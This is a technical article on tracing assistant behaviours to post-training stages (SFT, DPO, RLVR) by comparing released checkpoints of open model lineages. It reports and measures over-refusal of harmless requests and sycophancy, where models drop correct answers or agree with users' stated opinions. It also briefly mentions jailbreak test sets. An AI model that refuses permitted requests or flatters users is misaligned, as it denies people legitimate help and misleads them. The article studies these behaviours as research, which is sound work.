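# Locating the origin of assistant behaviors by comparing released training checkpoints

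## The stages of post-training and the checkpoints released after each

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers first train it on trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code. This pretraining yields a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because both occur on the web. To get an assistant that answers, declines some requests and keeps up a conversation, developers train the base model further. This further training is called post-training, and it proceeds in stages, each with its own data, objective and settings. Developers usually save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at the end of each stage. A base model and the successive checkpoints trained from it make up a lineage.

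Finished assistants have habits that base models lack or show only weakly. They refuse some requests, including harmless ones, agree with mistaken users (sycophancy), write long answers, and state wrong answers with confidence. Testing only the finished assistant cannot show which stage introduced a habit. If the developer has published a checkpoint after every stage, anyone can run the same test on each one and see after which stage the habit first appears. Few developers publish that many checkpoints, so the research depends heavily on a handful of open projects.

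A developer who knows which stage produced a behavior knows where to intervene. In *Olmo 3*, the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) found that their preference data favored long responses and that models became wordier after training on that data, so they capped the length gap between the two responses in their chat pairs at 100 tokens. This was much faster than redoing pretraining, which took about 47 days for the 32-billion-parameter model on Ai2's cluster, compared with about nine days for all of its post-training. Knowing the stage also rules out some remedies. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the loss of variety in answers through the same family and tried to reverse it at the time of use by suppressing the models' written reasoning. Accuracy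 fell and almost none of the variety returned, so restoring it requires changing the training.

### What each stage optimizes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. For a prompt $x$ and an example response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ stands for the probabilities that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns. If an example pairs a request to translate "good morning" into French with the response "Bonjour", training raises the probability of "Bonjour" after that request. Pretraining uses the same kind of loss on ordinary text. What is new in SFT is the text, and today much of it comes from teacher models, other language models whose outputs serve as the examples. Nothing in the loss separates a teacher's correct answers from its manner of giving them.

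Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs pairs: for each prompt a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$. It compares the model in training with a frozen reference model, normally the checkpoint from which the stage started, and defines an implicit reward for any response:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The reward is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference, and negative if less. The constant $\beta$ sets how much a given departure from the reference counts. The loss is then

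$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Given a question about the boiling point of water at sea level, with "100 °C" as the chosen response and "90 °C" as the rejected one, training widens the gap between their implicit rewards.

*SmolLM2* (2025), the report on a small open model from the company Hugging Face, gives a $\beta$ of 0.5. At the first step the model equals its reference, so both rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the rewards become about +0.35 and −0.35, and the loss falls to about 0.41.

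The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. A model can widen that difference by making the chosen response more probable, or by making both responses less probable but lowering the rejected one much more. Anchored preference optimization (APO), a variant of DPO, keeps the pairs and the implicit reward but adds anchors to the loss, which specify whether each response should become more or less probable than it was under the reference model. In one common form, the chosen response should become more probable and the rejected one less probable. Hugging Face used APO instead of DPO for SmolLM3, the successor to SmolLM2.

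Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does without example responses. The model writes its own, a program checks each one, and training maximizes the expected reward:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big], \qquad r(x,y) = 1 \text{ if } y \text{ passes the check, else } 0$$

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and used the method as the last stage of post-training, for skills such as mathematics and following instructions exactly. If the answer to a sum is 42, each sampled response that ends in 42 gets a reward of 1 and every other response gets 0.

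In the OLMo 3 version, the trainer samples several responses to one prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward. If one response in four is correct, it gets +0.75 and the other three get −0.25 each, so the update makes the correct response's tokens more probable and the others' tokens less probable. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every difference is zero and the trainer drops the group. A check of this kind does not measure tone, length or expressed confidence, but these can still change during this stage because whatever tends to accompany a correct answer also becomes more probable. Ettinger and colleagues also left out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting checkpoint.

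### The lineages that researchers can test

Tülu 3, also an Ai2 project, set the pattern of SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Lambert and colleagues started from Llama 3.1, Meta's base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (8B, 70B and 405B), and published the data and the weights after each stage at every size. In their own evaluation of the 405B models, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares answers with those of a rival assistant, was 30.4% after SFT, 49.8% after DPO and 51.4% after RLVR, so nearly all of the gain in chat came with DPO. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the score fell from 63.4 after SFT to 59.9 after DPO, then rose to 67.3 after RLVR. Each size has its own mixture of preference data, so differences between sizes at the DPO stage may partly reflect the data.

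For OLMo 2, Ai2 applied the Tülu 3 recipe to its own base models. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how assistants respond to different varieties of a language, lists the exact checkpoint chains for Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. The 1B OLMo 2 model has one more checkpoint than the other sizes, from an intermediate round of RLVR.

Apertus 1.5 applies reinforcement learning before DPO, the reverse of the Ai2 order. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studies what models encode and what they answer, using the 8B lineage's base, SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and final checkpoints. According to the technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the 8B model's last step is a short stage of self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO, unrelated to DPO), which aligns it with a written charter. The 70B release skips SDPO, so its final model is the DPO checkpoint. The DPO stage raised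 the charter-alignment score by 22.5 points at 8B, before SDPO, and by 21.3 at 70B, so a stage's stated purpose can be a poor guide to where a behavior first appears.

| Release | Starting point | Sizes | Published checkpoints, in training order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Llama 3.1 base | 8B, 70B, 405B | SFT → DPO → RLVR (final) |
| OLMo 2 | OLMo 2 base | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | SFT → DPO → RLVR (final); two RLVR checkpoints at 1B |
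| OLMo 3 Think | OLMo 3 base | 7B, 32B | SFT → DPO → RLVR (final); at 32B a second final version, OLMo 3.1 |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | OLMo 3 Think SFT | 7B, 32B | SFT → DPO → RLVR (final) |
| OLMo 3 RL-Zero | OLMo 3 base | 7B | RLVR only, with separate models for different kinds of task |
| SmolLM3 | SmolLM3 base | 3B | mid-training → SFT → APO |
| Apertus 1.5 | Apertus 1.5 base | 8B, 70B | at 8B: SFT → RL → DPO → SDPO (final); the 70B release is its DPO checkpoint |
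| Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 base | 8B, 70B, 405B | final Instruct model only |

For Llama 3.1, Meta published only the base and Instruct models. Lambert and colleagues count Llama 3 among the projects that moved to several rounds of training with several objectives, so comparing the two releases shows only the combined effect of those rounds. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the OLMo 2 report, that open weights of this sort are the final products of long pipelines and cannot support many kinds of research on model behavior. Tülu 3 fills part of the gap because it starts from the same base models and its intermediate checkpoints are public, but it cannot show what Meta's own stages did.

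Older and smaller lineages are also available. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of how post-training changes cooperation between models, assembled seven lineages with a base, an SFT and an "aligned" checkpoint each, 21 models in all. The aligned checkpoints come from different training methods. For OLMo 3, Tülu 3, SmolLM2 and Zephyr (a chat model that Hugging Face trained from Mistral 7B), the study used DPO checkpoints. For DeepSeekMath it used a model trained by reinforcement learning with the GRPO algorithm, which OLMo 3's reinforcement learning method also builds on. For InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade it used models trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences. A researcher could easily pick the wrong parent for InternLM2's SFT model, because its developers published two pretrained 7B models and the SFT model descends from the one that did not receive additional pretraining.

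Even the right base model may have trained on assistant-like text before post-training begins. After the main pretraining run, Ai2 puts its base models through mid-training, a shorter run on selected text. The pool of text for OLMo 2's mid-training included 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a collection of instructions with answers. For OLMo 3, the team deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. A habit that the base model already shows may therefore come from assistant-like text. SmolLM3's mid-training checkpoints are useful here because they let researchers test a model between ordinary pretraining and SFT.

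### How the OLMo 3 routes branch

OLMo 3 is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because Ai2 used three post-training routes to turn the same 7B base model into three kinds of assistant. The Think route produces a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct route produces one that answers directly. The RL-Zero route skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model. Ai2 trained separate RL-Zero models for mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, and one on a mixture.

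The three routes are not independent, however, because Instruct SFT starts from the Think SFT checkpoint, as Karouzos and colleagues state and the OLMo 3 report confirms. Ettinger and colleagues call this a warm start and tested it on an intermediate 7B model. The average benchmark score after Instruct SFT was 47.8 with Think SFT first and 44.5 without it. Response length hardly changed, and no traces of the reasoning format remained in the answers.

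Instruct SFT starts from the Think SFT checkpoint, but the usual listings omit this step. *Answering in the User's Variety* shows OLMo 3 7B going directly from the base model to Instruct SFT, and Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT* lists Instruct SFT directly below the base model. The card names the Think dataset next to the Instruct dataset under SFT, but this doesn't establish that one stage followed the other, because the card also names both under DPO and RLVR, where the report describes separate Instruct mixtures. Subtracting the base model's score from that of Instruct SFT measures the effect of two rounds of SFT, on about 4.4 million examples in total. Isolating the Instruct SFT stage requires subtracting the Think SFT checkpoint's score instead.

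| OLMo 3 stage | Size of data | Source of the responses or rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Think SFT | 2,268,468 examples (7B); 2,253,916 (32B) | reasoning and answers, mostly from the teacher models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 |
| Think DPO | 200,000 pairs | a stronger and a weaker model |
| Think RLVR | 104,869 prompts | programs; a model judge for general chat |
| Instruct SFT | 2,152,112 examples | several sources, including GPT-4.1; reasoning removed |
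| Instruct DPO | 259,922 pairs | stronger and weaker models, plus pairs that a GPT model judged |
| Instruct RLVR | 171,950 prompts | programs; a model judge for general chat |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | about 13,300 prompts | programs |

The pairs of stronger and weaker responses follow delta learning, the idea that a model learns more from the difference between the two responses than from the quality of the chosen one. Nathan Lambert, who worked on both Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, writes in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* (2025) that the team converged on a method for the Think model very similar to SmolLM3's.

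According to the published counts, safety prompts make up about 4% of Think SFT at 7B and 5% of Instruct SFT. Their share of the preference data is about 6% for Think and 10% for Instruct. The reinforcement-learning (RL) mixtures have no safety category; their prompts cover instruction following, mathematics, code and general chat. Both routes use the same RL method, but Instruct has about 67,000 more prompts, with easier mathematics and code, and skips a step that removed prompts the model could already solve. Karouzos and colleagues therefore simplify when they describe the RL stage as the same for both routes.

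How Ai2 selected its published checkpoints and how long it trained them both affect how to read the arrows in these lineages. The final Think SFT weights are a weighted average of two runs with different learning rates. For Instruct, the team ran reinforcement learning from two DPO candidates and kept one result after weighing scores, answer length and informal trials by hand. OLMo 3 Think 32B stopped after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, and OLMo 3.1 Think 32B is the same run continued to 2,300. The score on IFBench, a test of precise instruction following, rose from 47.6 to 68.1 with no change of data or objective. Ai2 has also published checkpoints from within stages, labeled by step number, so researchers can look for where a behavior arises within a stage.

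### How far the rewards are verifiable

Ai2's model card labels the last OLMo 3 stage RLVR, but Ettinger and colleagues describe its rewards as a mixture of verifiable ones and scores from a language model. For mathematics, a program compares the answer with a reference answer. For code, it runs test cases, and for instruction following, it checks every constraint in the prompt. For general chat, a language model gives the response a score between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer. The judge is Qwen3 32B with its reasoning mode off, and the same model wrote chosen responses for the DPO stage.

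General chat accounts for 21,387 of the 104,869 prompts in the Think mixture (about 20%) and 49,950 of the 171,950 in the Instruct mixture (about 29%). Some of these rewards aren't just matters of taste, since one of the three chat sources consists of college-level questions with objective answers, and the team extracted reference answers for another. The judge appears to score only the prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, on general quality alone. These make up about 7% of the Think mixture and 11% of the Instruct mixture.

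When Ettinger and colleagues trained on instruction following alone, scores on the target test rose but scores on AlpacaEval, which measures chat quality, fell. AlpacaEval scores held up with the full training mixture, which they credit to the judge's rewards. This stage therefore optimizes style as well as correctness, and a change in tone or length after it is not necessarily a side effect of rewarding correct answers. This complication does not apply to the RL-Zero models for mathematics, code and instruction following, or to Tülu 3, whose RLVR data consist of grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints.

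## What the difference between two checkpoints can show

Suppose that a team puts the same 1,000 harmless requests to every checkpoint in a lineage and counts how many each one refuses. Let $B(\theta)$ be the score of the checkpoint with weights $\theta$. The stage difference of stage $k$ is the score after the stage minus the score before it:

$$\Delta_k = B(\theta_k) - B(\theta_{k-1})$$

If the SFT checkpoint refuses 5% of the requests and the DPO checkpoint refuses 12%, the stage difference of DPO is 7 percentage points. The stage differences of a lineage add up to the total change from the base model to the final one.

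Those 7 points are the effect of the whole DPO stage, as the developer ran it, compared with stopping after SFT. A developer who is deciding which of the two checkpoints to release needs nothing more. To attribute the 7 points to the DPO objective, though, one has to compare it with another objective on the same data. Write $B(o, d, s, \theta)$ for the score after training from weights $\theta$ with objective $o$, data $d$ and settings $s$. Then

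$$\Delta_k = B(o_k, d_k, s_k, \theta_{k-1}) - B(\theta_{k-1})$$

$$\text{effect of the objective} = B(o_k, d_k, s_k, \theta_{k-1}) - B(o', d_k, s_k, \theta_{k-1})$$

where $o'$ is the alternative objective. The two quantities are equal only if $B(o', d_k, s_k, \theta_{k-1}) = B(\theta_{k-1})$, that is, if training on the same data with the alternative objective would have left the score where it was. This is often hard to believe. If many of the chosen responses in a preference dataset are refusals, plain SFT on those chosen responses would probably raise the refusal rate too.

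### What changes along with the objective

In a typical lineage, the SFT and DPO checkpoints differ in training objective, prompts, responses, the teacher models that wrote the responses, number of examples, learning rate and starting weights. The base model and the SFT checkpoint also differ in chat template, the fixed set of markers around each turn of a conversation. A base model has seen little or no text in that form.

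A behavior may change more in one training stage than in another simply because that stage presents more examples. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tracked sycophancy through the training of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 and estimated how many examples each stage presents, counting repeated passes over the data. SFT presented about 43 times as many examples as preference training for SmolLM3, 17 times as many for OLMo 3 and 7 times as many for Tülu 3. If an SFT example and a preference pair had the same influence on a behavior, the behavior would still change much more during SFT. Example counts are a crude measure of training, though, because a preference pair contains two responses and a higher learning rate makes each example move the weights further. SFT on 43 times as many examples therefore shouldn't be expected to have 43 times the effect.

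In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They note that they can locate a change but cannot isolate its cause, because corpora, objectives, training duration and model size change together. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages and also leave open which part of a training recipe produces which property.

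Claims about when a behavior emerges are safer than claims about what caused it. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu et al., 2026) reports that each model's own response conventions emerge during SFT and that preference optimization later reshapes some of them. That can be true whether the data or the objective is responsible.

### Two datasets and two objectives

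Four training runs from the same starting checkpoint, using SFT and DPO on each of two datasets, would separate the effect of the data from the effect of the objective. Dataset A is ordinary SFT data and dataset B is preference data. SFT on dataset B uses only the chosen responses. DPO on dataset A needs a rejected response for every prompt, which a weaker model can write. The invented numbers below give the increase in refusals of harmless requests, in percentage points above the starting checkpoint.

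| Invented numbers | Dataset A (SFT data) | Dataset B (preference data) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT objective | +2 | +9 |
| DPO objective | +4 | +12 |

Comparing all four cells shows that most of the rise comes from the data. Replacing dataset A with dataset B adds 7 points under SFT and 8 under DPO, while replacing SFT with DPO adds 2 points on dataset A and 3 on dataset B.

A released lineage contains SFT on dataset A and DPO on dataset B, so an outsider sees only the +2 and the +12. If the two missing values were +3 for SFT on dataset B and +11 for DPO on dataset A, the objective would add 9 points on either dataset, and the data would add only 1. If both missing values were +2, neither the new data nor the new objective would add anything alone, and the extra 10 points would come from the combination. The published checkpoints would look the same in each case.

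Real lineages are a little harder to interpret than the table suggests, because DPO starts from the SFT checkpoint, so the +12 applies to different starting weights. Dataset A's two cells also do not use exactly the same data, because DPO adds rejected responses. "The same data" is even harder to define for RLVR, which has prompts and a checking program but no responses. One could run SFT on sampled responses that pass the check, but the model being trained would not have written them, whereas in RLVR it writes its own responses throughout training.

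Filling the missing cells requires retraining. Huang and Cai list one sycophancy study that did this, with separate training runs for data and for objective.

The OLMo 3 routes supply part of a comparison without any retraining, because Think and Instruct apply the same three kinds of objective in the same order to different data. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how far apart their meanings were, using the distance between numerical representations of the sentences. Averaged over 15 tasks, the variety that remained after each stage, as a share of the base model's, was:

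| OLMo 3 7B route | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |

DPO reduced variety by 4 points on the Think route and 23 on the Instruct route, so the effect of an objective measured in one lineage can't be assumed to hold in another. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data determines the loss of variety. But the two routes also start from different weights, so comparing them supports only the claim that the stage where the loss occurs varies along with the data.

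### Order, starting weights and ceilings

Suppose that either SFT or DPO alone would raise refusals from 5% to 12%, and that neither adds anything after the other. If a lineage runs SFT first, the stage difference is 7 points for SFT and zero for DPO. If it runs DPO first, the values swap. The zero for DPO in the first lineage is a correct measurement, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that DPO does not cause refusals.

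Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO removed little variety on the Think route because SFT had already removed most of it. The results support this only partly, because the gap between the routes persists in relative terms. DPO removed about 11% of the variety left after Think SFT and about 37% of that left after Instruct SFT. A floor near a third of the base model's variety would explain the results on both routes, but differences between their DPO datasets might also explain them.

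Training methods also depend on the checkpoint they start from. The DPO loss uses the starting checkpoint as its reference model, so the same preference pairs define a different loss after a different SFT stage. OLMo 3's reinforcement learning drops a prompt when all the sampled responses are right or all are wrong, so which prompts change the weights depends on what the starting checkpoint can already solve. Apertus 1.5 runs reinforcement learning before DPO, so the difference across its DPO stage is not directly comparable with Ai2's.

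Subtracting the wrong predecessor can even reverse the sign of the difference. Karouzos and colleagues report a 38-point loss at Instruct SFT, measured from the base model. But Instruct SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint, and measured from there, the change is a 24-point gain, from 38% to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues point out that this gain may come from the broader Instruct data or from the effect of any further SFT on a model whose answers have already narrowed.

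A score near the end of its scale cannot move much further. Huang and Cai found four final models that abandoned an earlier answer with a probability of 97% or more when the user stated the opposite opinion, so no later training stage could have raised that probability much. They therefore compare models question by question in log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper limit. A rise of 2 in log-odds takes a probability from 50% to 88%, but from 97% only to 99.6%.

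Which training stage appears more responsible for a behavior can depend on whether the change is measured in percentage points or log-odds. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, the share of Tülu 3 answers that agreed with the user's stated opinion was 72.1% for the base model, 84.8% after SFT and 92.0% after DPO. The share rose by 12.7 percentage points with SFT and 7.2 with DPO, so SFT appears to matter far more. Converting the same averages to log-odds gives increases of 0.77 for SFT and 0.72 for DPO, which are nearly equal.

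Some scores combine two quantities that training can change separately. Yao and colleagues measured how often a model switches to a wrong answer that the user suggests. A model switches only if the suggestion's effect is larger than the lead in log-probability that the model's own answer had over the suggested one. Post-training made the typical lead about two to twenty times as large, so models switched less often even where the suggestion moved them as far as before. Tests of this kind also count only the questions that a checkpoint first answers correctly, and that set changes from stage to stage. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the Llama 3.1 8B base model answered 41% correctly and the Instruct model 58%, so their switching rates are averages over different questions.

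### One training run per stage

Developers normally publish one run of each stage. A second run with the same data and settings but another random seed, which fixes such things as the order of the examples and the sampled responses in reinforcement learning, would end in somewhat different weights and a somewhat different score. The variance of a measured score $\hat{B}$ therefore has two parts:

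$$\text{Var}(\hat{B}) = \sigma^2_{\text{run}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test items, $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$ is the variance between items, and $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ is the variance between training runs. Researchers usually estimate only the part from the items. In a bootstrap, they resample the test items with replacement, recompute the score, repeat this many times, and report the range that contains 95% of the results.

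For a refusal rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±3 points with 1,000 test items and about ±1 with 10,000. If repeated runs of the training stage varied with a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure), the uncertainty about the recipe's effect would be about ±6 points even with 10,000 items, and adding more would barely reduce it.

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) compared how well a classifier recovers a fact from a model's internal state and from its output scores. They note that their bootstrap interval resamples test episodes and does not cover training seeds or prompt templates. Huang and Cai give the same caution about their own intervals. Among related work, they list one study, on cognitive biases, that used three random seeds for each of four configurations.

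A confidence interval over test items is enough for an audit of how one released model behaves. A claim about what DPO does to models in general requires data on how results vary between training runs, which a single lineage does not provide. The published run may also be unusual, since developers choose which run to release, as Ai2 did for OLMo 3 Instruct.

Agreement between model families can partly substitute for repeated training runs. On a benchmark of advice that protects the user's self-image, Yang and colleagues found that scores rose at SFT in all three families, by 35, 31 and 27 points. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain three rises that large. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of their nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. Reruns could plausibly reverse some of these changes.

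### Influence from upstream

A behavior that first appears at SFT may have originated in another company's preference training. The teacher models that write SFT responses have mostly been through preference training or reinforcement learning themselves. Karouzos and colleagues name GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 among the sources for OLMo 3's Instruct SFT data. If human raters rewarded a teacher for flattery, its responses will contain flattery, and a student that learns to reproduce them will pick up the habit before its own preference training begins. The checkpoints would correctly show the habit appearing at SFT, even though it came from human preferences.

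Yang and colleagues list as a limitation that frontier models generated a sizable portion of the SFT data, and that those models had themselves undergone preference training with recipes that are not public. As a preliminary check, they measured how strongly text from a public Stanford dataset of human preferences activates an internal direction that they associate with sycophancy. The dataset scored lower than the SFT data and the preference data of every family. This is some evidence about one collection of human preferences, but it doesn't show how preference training affected the frontier models. A cleaner test would train the same base model on responses from a model that had no preference training.

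Influence can also enter before SFT, through the base model. Huang and Cai followed OLMo 3 7B into mid-training, where instruction data first appear in quantity. They measured how much more often the model abandons an earlier answer after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark. The difference rose from 0.24 at the end of main pretraining to 0.59 at step 2,000 of mid-training. A comparison that starts from the finished base model cannot show this rise. Instruction data do not always have such an effect. The first version of Apertus had instruction-style sources in its pretraining mix, but its 8B model stayed low on the same measure until SFT.

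The apparent effect of SFT on SmolLM3 reverses when the reference is the mid-training checkpoint instead of the base model. Yang and colleagues measured how often a model gives up a correct answer for a wrong one after a rebuttal. The rate was 65.9% for the base model, 24.5% after mid-training and 53.4% after SFT. SFT seems to have lowered the rate by 12.5 points when compared with the base model, but it raised the rate by 28.9 points from the mid-training checkpoint it started from.

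### Getting a base model to answer

Every SFT stage difference needs a score for a model that was never trained to answer, and researchers have to choose a prompt format that gets an answer out of it. Let $e$ be the format used for the base model and $c$ the chat template used for the SFT checkpoint. The measured difference then splits into two parts:

$$B(\theta_{\text{SFT}}, c) - B(\theta_{\text{base}}, e) = \big[B(\theta_{\text{SFT}}, c) - B(\theta_{\text{SFT}}, e)\big] + \big[B(\theta_{\text{SFT}}, e) - B(\theta_{\text{base}}, e)\big]$$

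Comparing the SFT checkpoint's behavior across the two formats measures the effect of changing the format, and comparing the two checkpoints in the same format measures the effect of changing the weights. Researchers who run every checkpoint in both formats can estimate each effect separately, while those who test each checkpoint only in its native format get the sum of the two.

The simplest format is a completion prompt, a question followed by "Answer:", which the base model continues. Base models sometimes wrote further questions instead of answering. Yang and colleagues removed these replies from one test by searching for telltale phrases, and in another test they had a language model screen the replies for coherence. Filtering keeps the replies that most resemble an assistant's, so it can hide part of what SFT changed. Without filtering, rambling text counts as the absence of the behavior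 and can inflate the difference. The large rises at SFT in advice that protects the user's self-image came from comparing base models given a completion prompt with later checkpoints given a chat template, so some of the rise may be due to format.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, left base models out of their comparison of stages because they judged that task-specific prompting would confound it. They found that a model's repeated answers to an open question are already very similar after SFT, and that DPO and RLVR add only a little. Because the comparison includes no stage before SFT, it can't show the effect of SFT itself. As they acknowledge, SFT may have created the similarity or revealed a tendency that the base model already had.

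Another option is to run the base model in the chat template of its post-trained version. Yao and colleagues ran every checkpoint in both the plain and the chat format. For most base models, the template changed the median lead of the preferred answer by less than half a logit, but the lead of the Llama 3.1 base model fell by up to 1.3 logits. (Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities, and the difference between two logits equals the difference between the corresponding log-probabilities.) The format mattered more for some finished assistants. The lead of Mistral's Instruct model was roughly 5 to 8 logits in the plain format and 14 to 16 in the chat format. Comparing a base model in the plain format with this assistant in the chat format would therefore lead researchers to attribute to post-training a large increase in the lead that comes from the template.

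A borrowed template can also remove a model from the comparison. The OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn of a conversation, so Yao and colleagues excluded it from that test. Their finding that base models mostly keep their answers when a user objects therefore rests on three models. How this behavior differs between OLMo 2's base and SFT checkpoints is unknown.

Plain "User:" and "Assistant:" tags are a compromise, since base models were trained on web transcripts in that form. The tags can also change a model's behavior. An OLMo 2 base model gave more weight to the user's opinion than to a professor's with a completion prompt, but more to the professor's with tags. Huang and Cai use tags for their main results and screen each checkpoint with questions that have known answers to check that it follows the format. The mid-training rise in OLMo 3 appears with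 tags but cannot be confirmed with the chat template, because the early checkpoints fail the screening in that format.

Few-shot prompts put worked examples before the real question, and a base model tends to copy the length, tone and layout of the sample answers. If those answers have headings and bullet points, the base model will probably produce them too, and SFT will seem to add little formatting. If they are plain one-line answers, the same SFT stage will seem to have introduced all of it. A prompt can also describe an assistant and let the base model play the part, which draws on whatever the web contains about how assistants talk. Fortier and colleagues tried completion, few-shot and persona prompts on base models and report that prompting alone can narrow the answers in a way that resembles a finished assistant. The difference in variety measured across an SFT stage therefore depends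 on how assistant-like the base model's prompt already was.

Sampling settings also affect the comparison. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every OLMo 3 model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. A lower temperature favors the most probable tokens and makes the answers more alike. Using the same temperature for every model keeps the comparison fair in one respect, but 0.6 probably understates how varied the base model's answers are in normal use, and therefore how much variety is lost at SFT.

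## Refusal, stage by stage

Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, such as writing a phishing email. Assistants also sometimes refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. For example, an assistant that declines to explain how to kill a stalled computer process has probably reacted to the word "kill". A training stage can change how often a model refuses harmful requests without changing how often it refuses harmless ones, so a claim that refusal appears at some stage needs tests on both kinds of request.

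AdvBench and HarmBench consist of harmful requests, and the score is the share that the model refuses. To evaluate Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues used 321 HarmBench prompts on subjects such as cybercrime, harassment and illegal drugs. Do-Anything-Now adds jailbreaks, wordings that people devised to get around a model's training. The usual test for over-refusal is XSTest, which has 200 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones through homonyms, figures of speech or questions about historical events. In the Tülu 3 evaluation, a separate classifier, WildGuard, labeled each reply a refusal or an answer.

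Overall accuracy on XSTest is easy to misread, so refusal rates on safe and unsafe prompts have to be read separately. A model that refuses everything gets 200 of the 450 prompts right (44%), and a model that refuses nothing gets 250 right (56%).

### Safety scores in the Tülu 3 lineage

Lambert and colleagues summarize safety as the average score on six tests. All six count refusals of harmful requests, and two of them, XSTest and WildJailbreak, also count answers to harmless ones.

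| Size | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Llama 3.1 Instruct, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 75.2 |
| 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 76.5 |
| 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 86.8 |

The score is highest after SFT at every size. DPO lowers it by 5.9 points at 8B, 5.4 at 70B and 2.2 at 405B, while RLVR changes it by less than 2 points in either direction. When the team repeated SFT at 70B with three random seeds, the average over all benchmarks ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, so the RLVR changes could plausibly disappear in a rerun. The drop after DPO is harder to attribute to random variation because it is larger and occurs at all three sizes.

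The lower average after DPO could mean that the model answers more harmful requests, refuses more harmless ones, or both. The average combines the two kinds of refusal and gives far more weight to harmful requests. A model that refused everything would score 100 on four of the tests and 44 on XSTest, so even with 0 on WildJailbreak it would average 74, about the same as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

A fall of 5.9 points in the average of six tests is a total loss of about 35 points. If over-refusal alone caused it, the whole loss would have to come from XSTest and WildJailbreak, nearly 18 points each if split equally. On XSTest, that means about 80 more refusals among the 250 harmless prompts. A jump that large in one stage seems unlikely, so the 8B model probably became somewhat more willing to answer harmful requests.

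One explanation is the way the team built its preference pairs. For each prompt, GPT-4o rated four responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, but not on safety. The response with the highest mean became the chosen one, and the team drew the rejected one at random from those with lower means. A full answer to a borderline request will probably get better marks for helpfulness and instruction following than a polite refusal, and DPO then makes the refusal less probable. This explanation is a conjecture. A different judge would probably not have changed the result much, since the safety average after DPO stayed between 61.6 and 62.8 in a trial with five judges on the same 10,000 prompts.

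These scores probably make the SFT checkpoint look better than it is. Lambert and colleagues kept a set of unseen benchmarks to check whether they had tuned their recipe too closely to the ones they tracked during development, but that set contains no safety test. WildJailbreak also supplies both training and test prompts. They removed the training prompts that overlapped with the safety tests, 0.7% of the WildJailbreak data, but prompts from the same source still resemble each other in style.

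### Where the safety data went

Developers choose the stages at which a model sees examples of refusal. In Tülu 3, safety and non-compliance prompts make up 110,983 of the 939,344 SFT prompts (about 12%) and 63,695 of the 425,145 prompts in the DPO pool (about 15%), although no single model size used the whole pool. The RLVR data contains none. OLMo 3 follows the same pattern with smaller shares.

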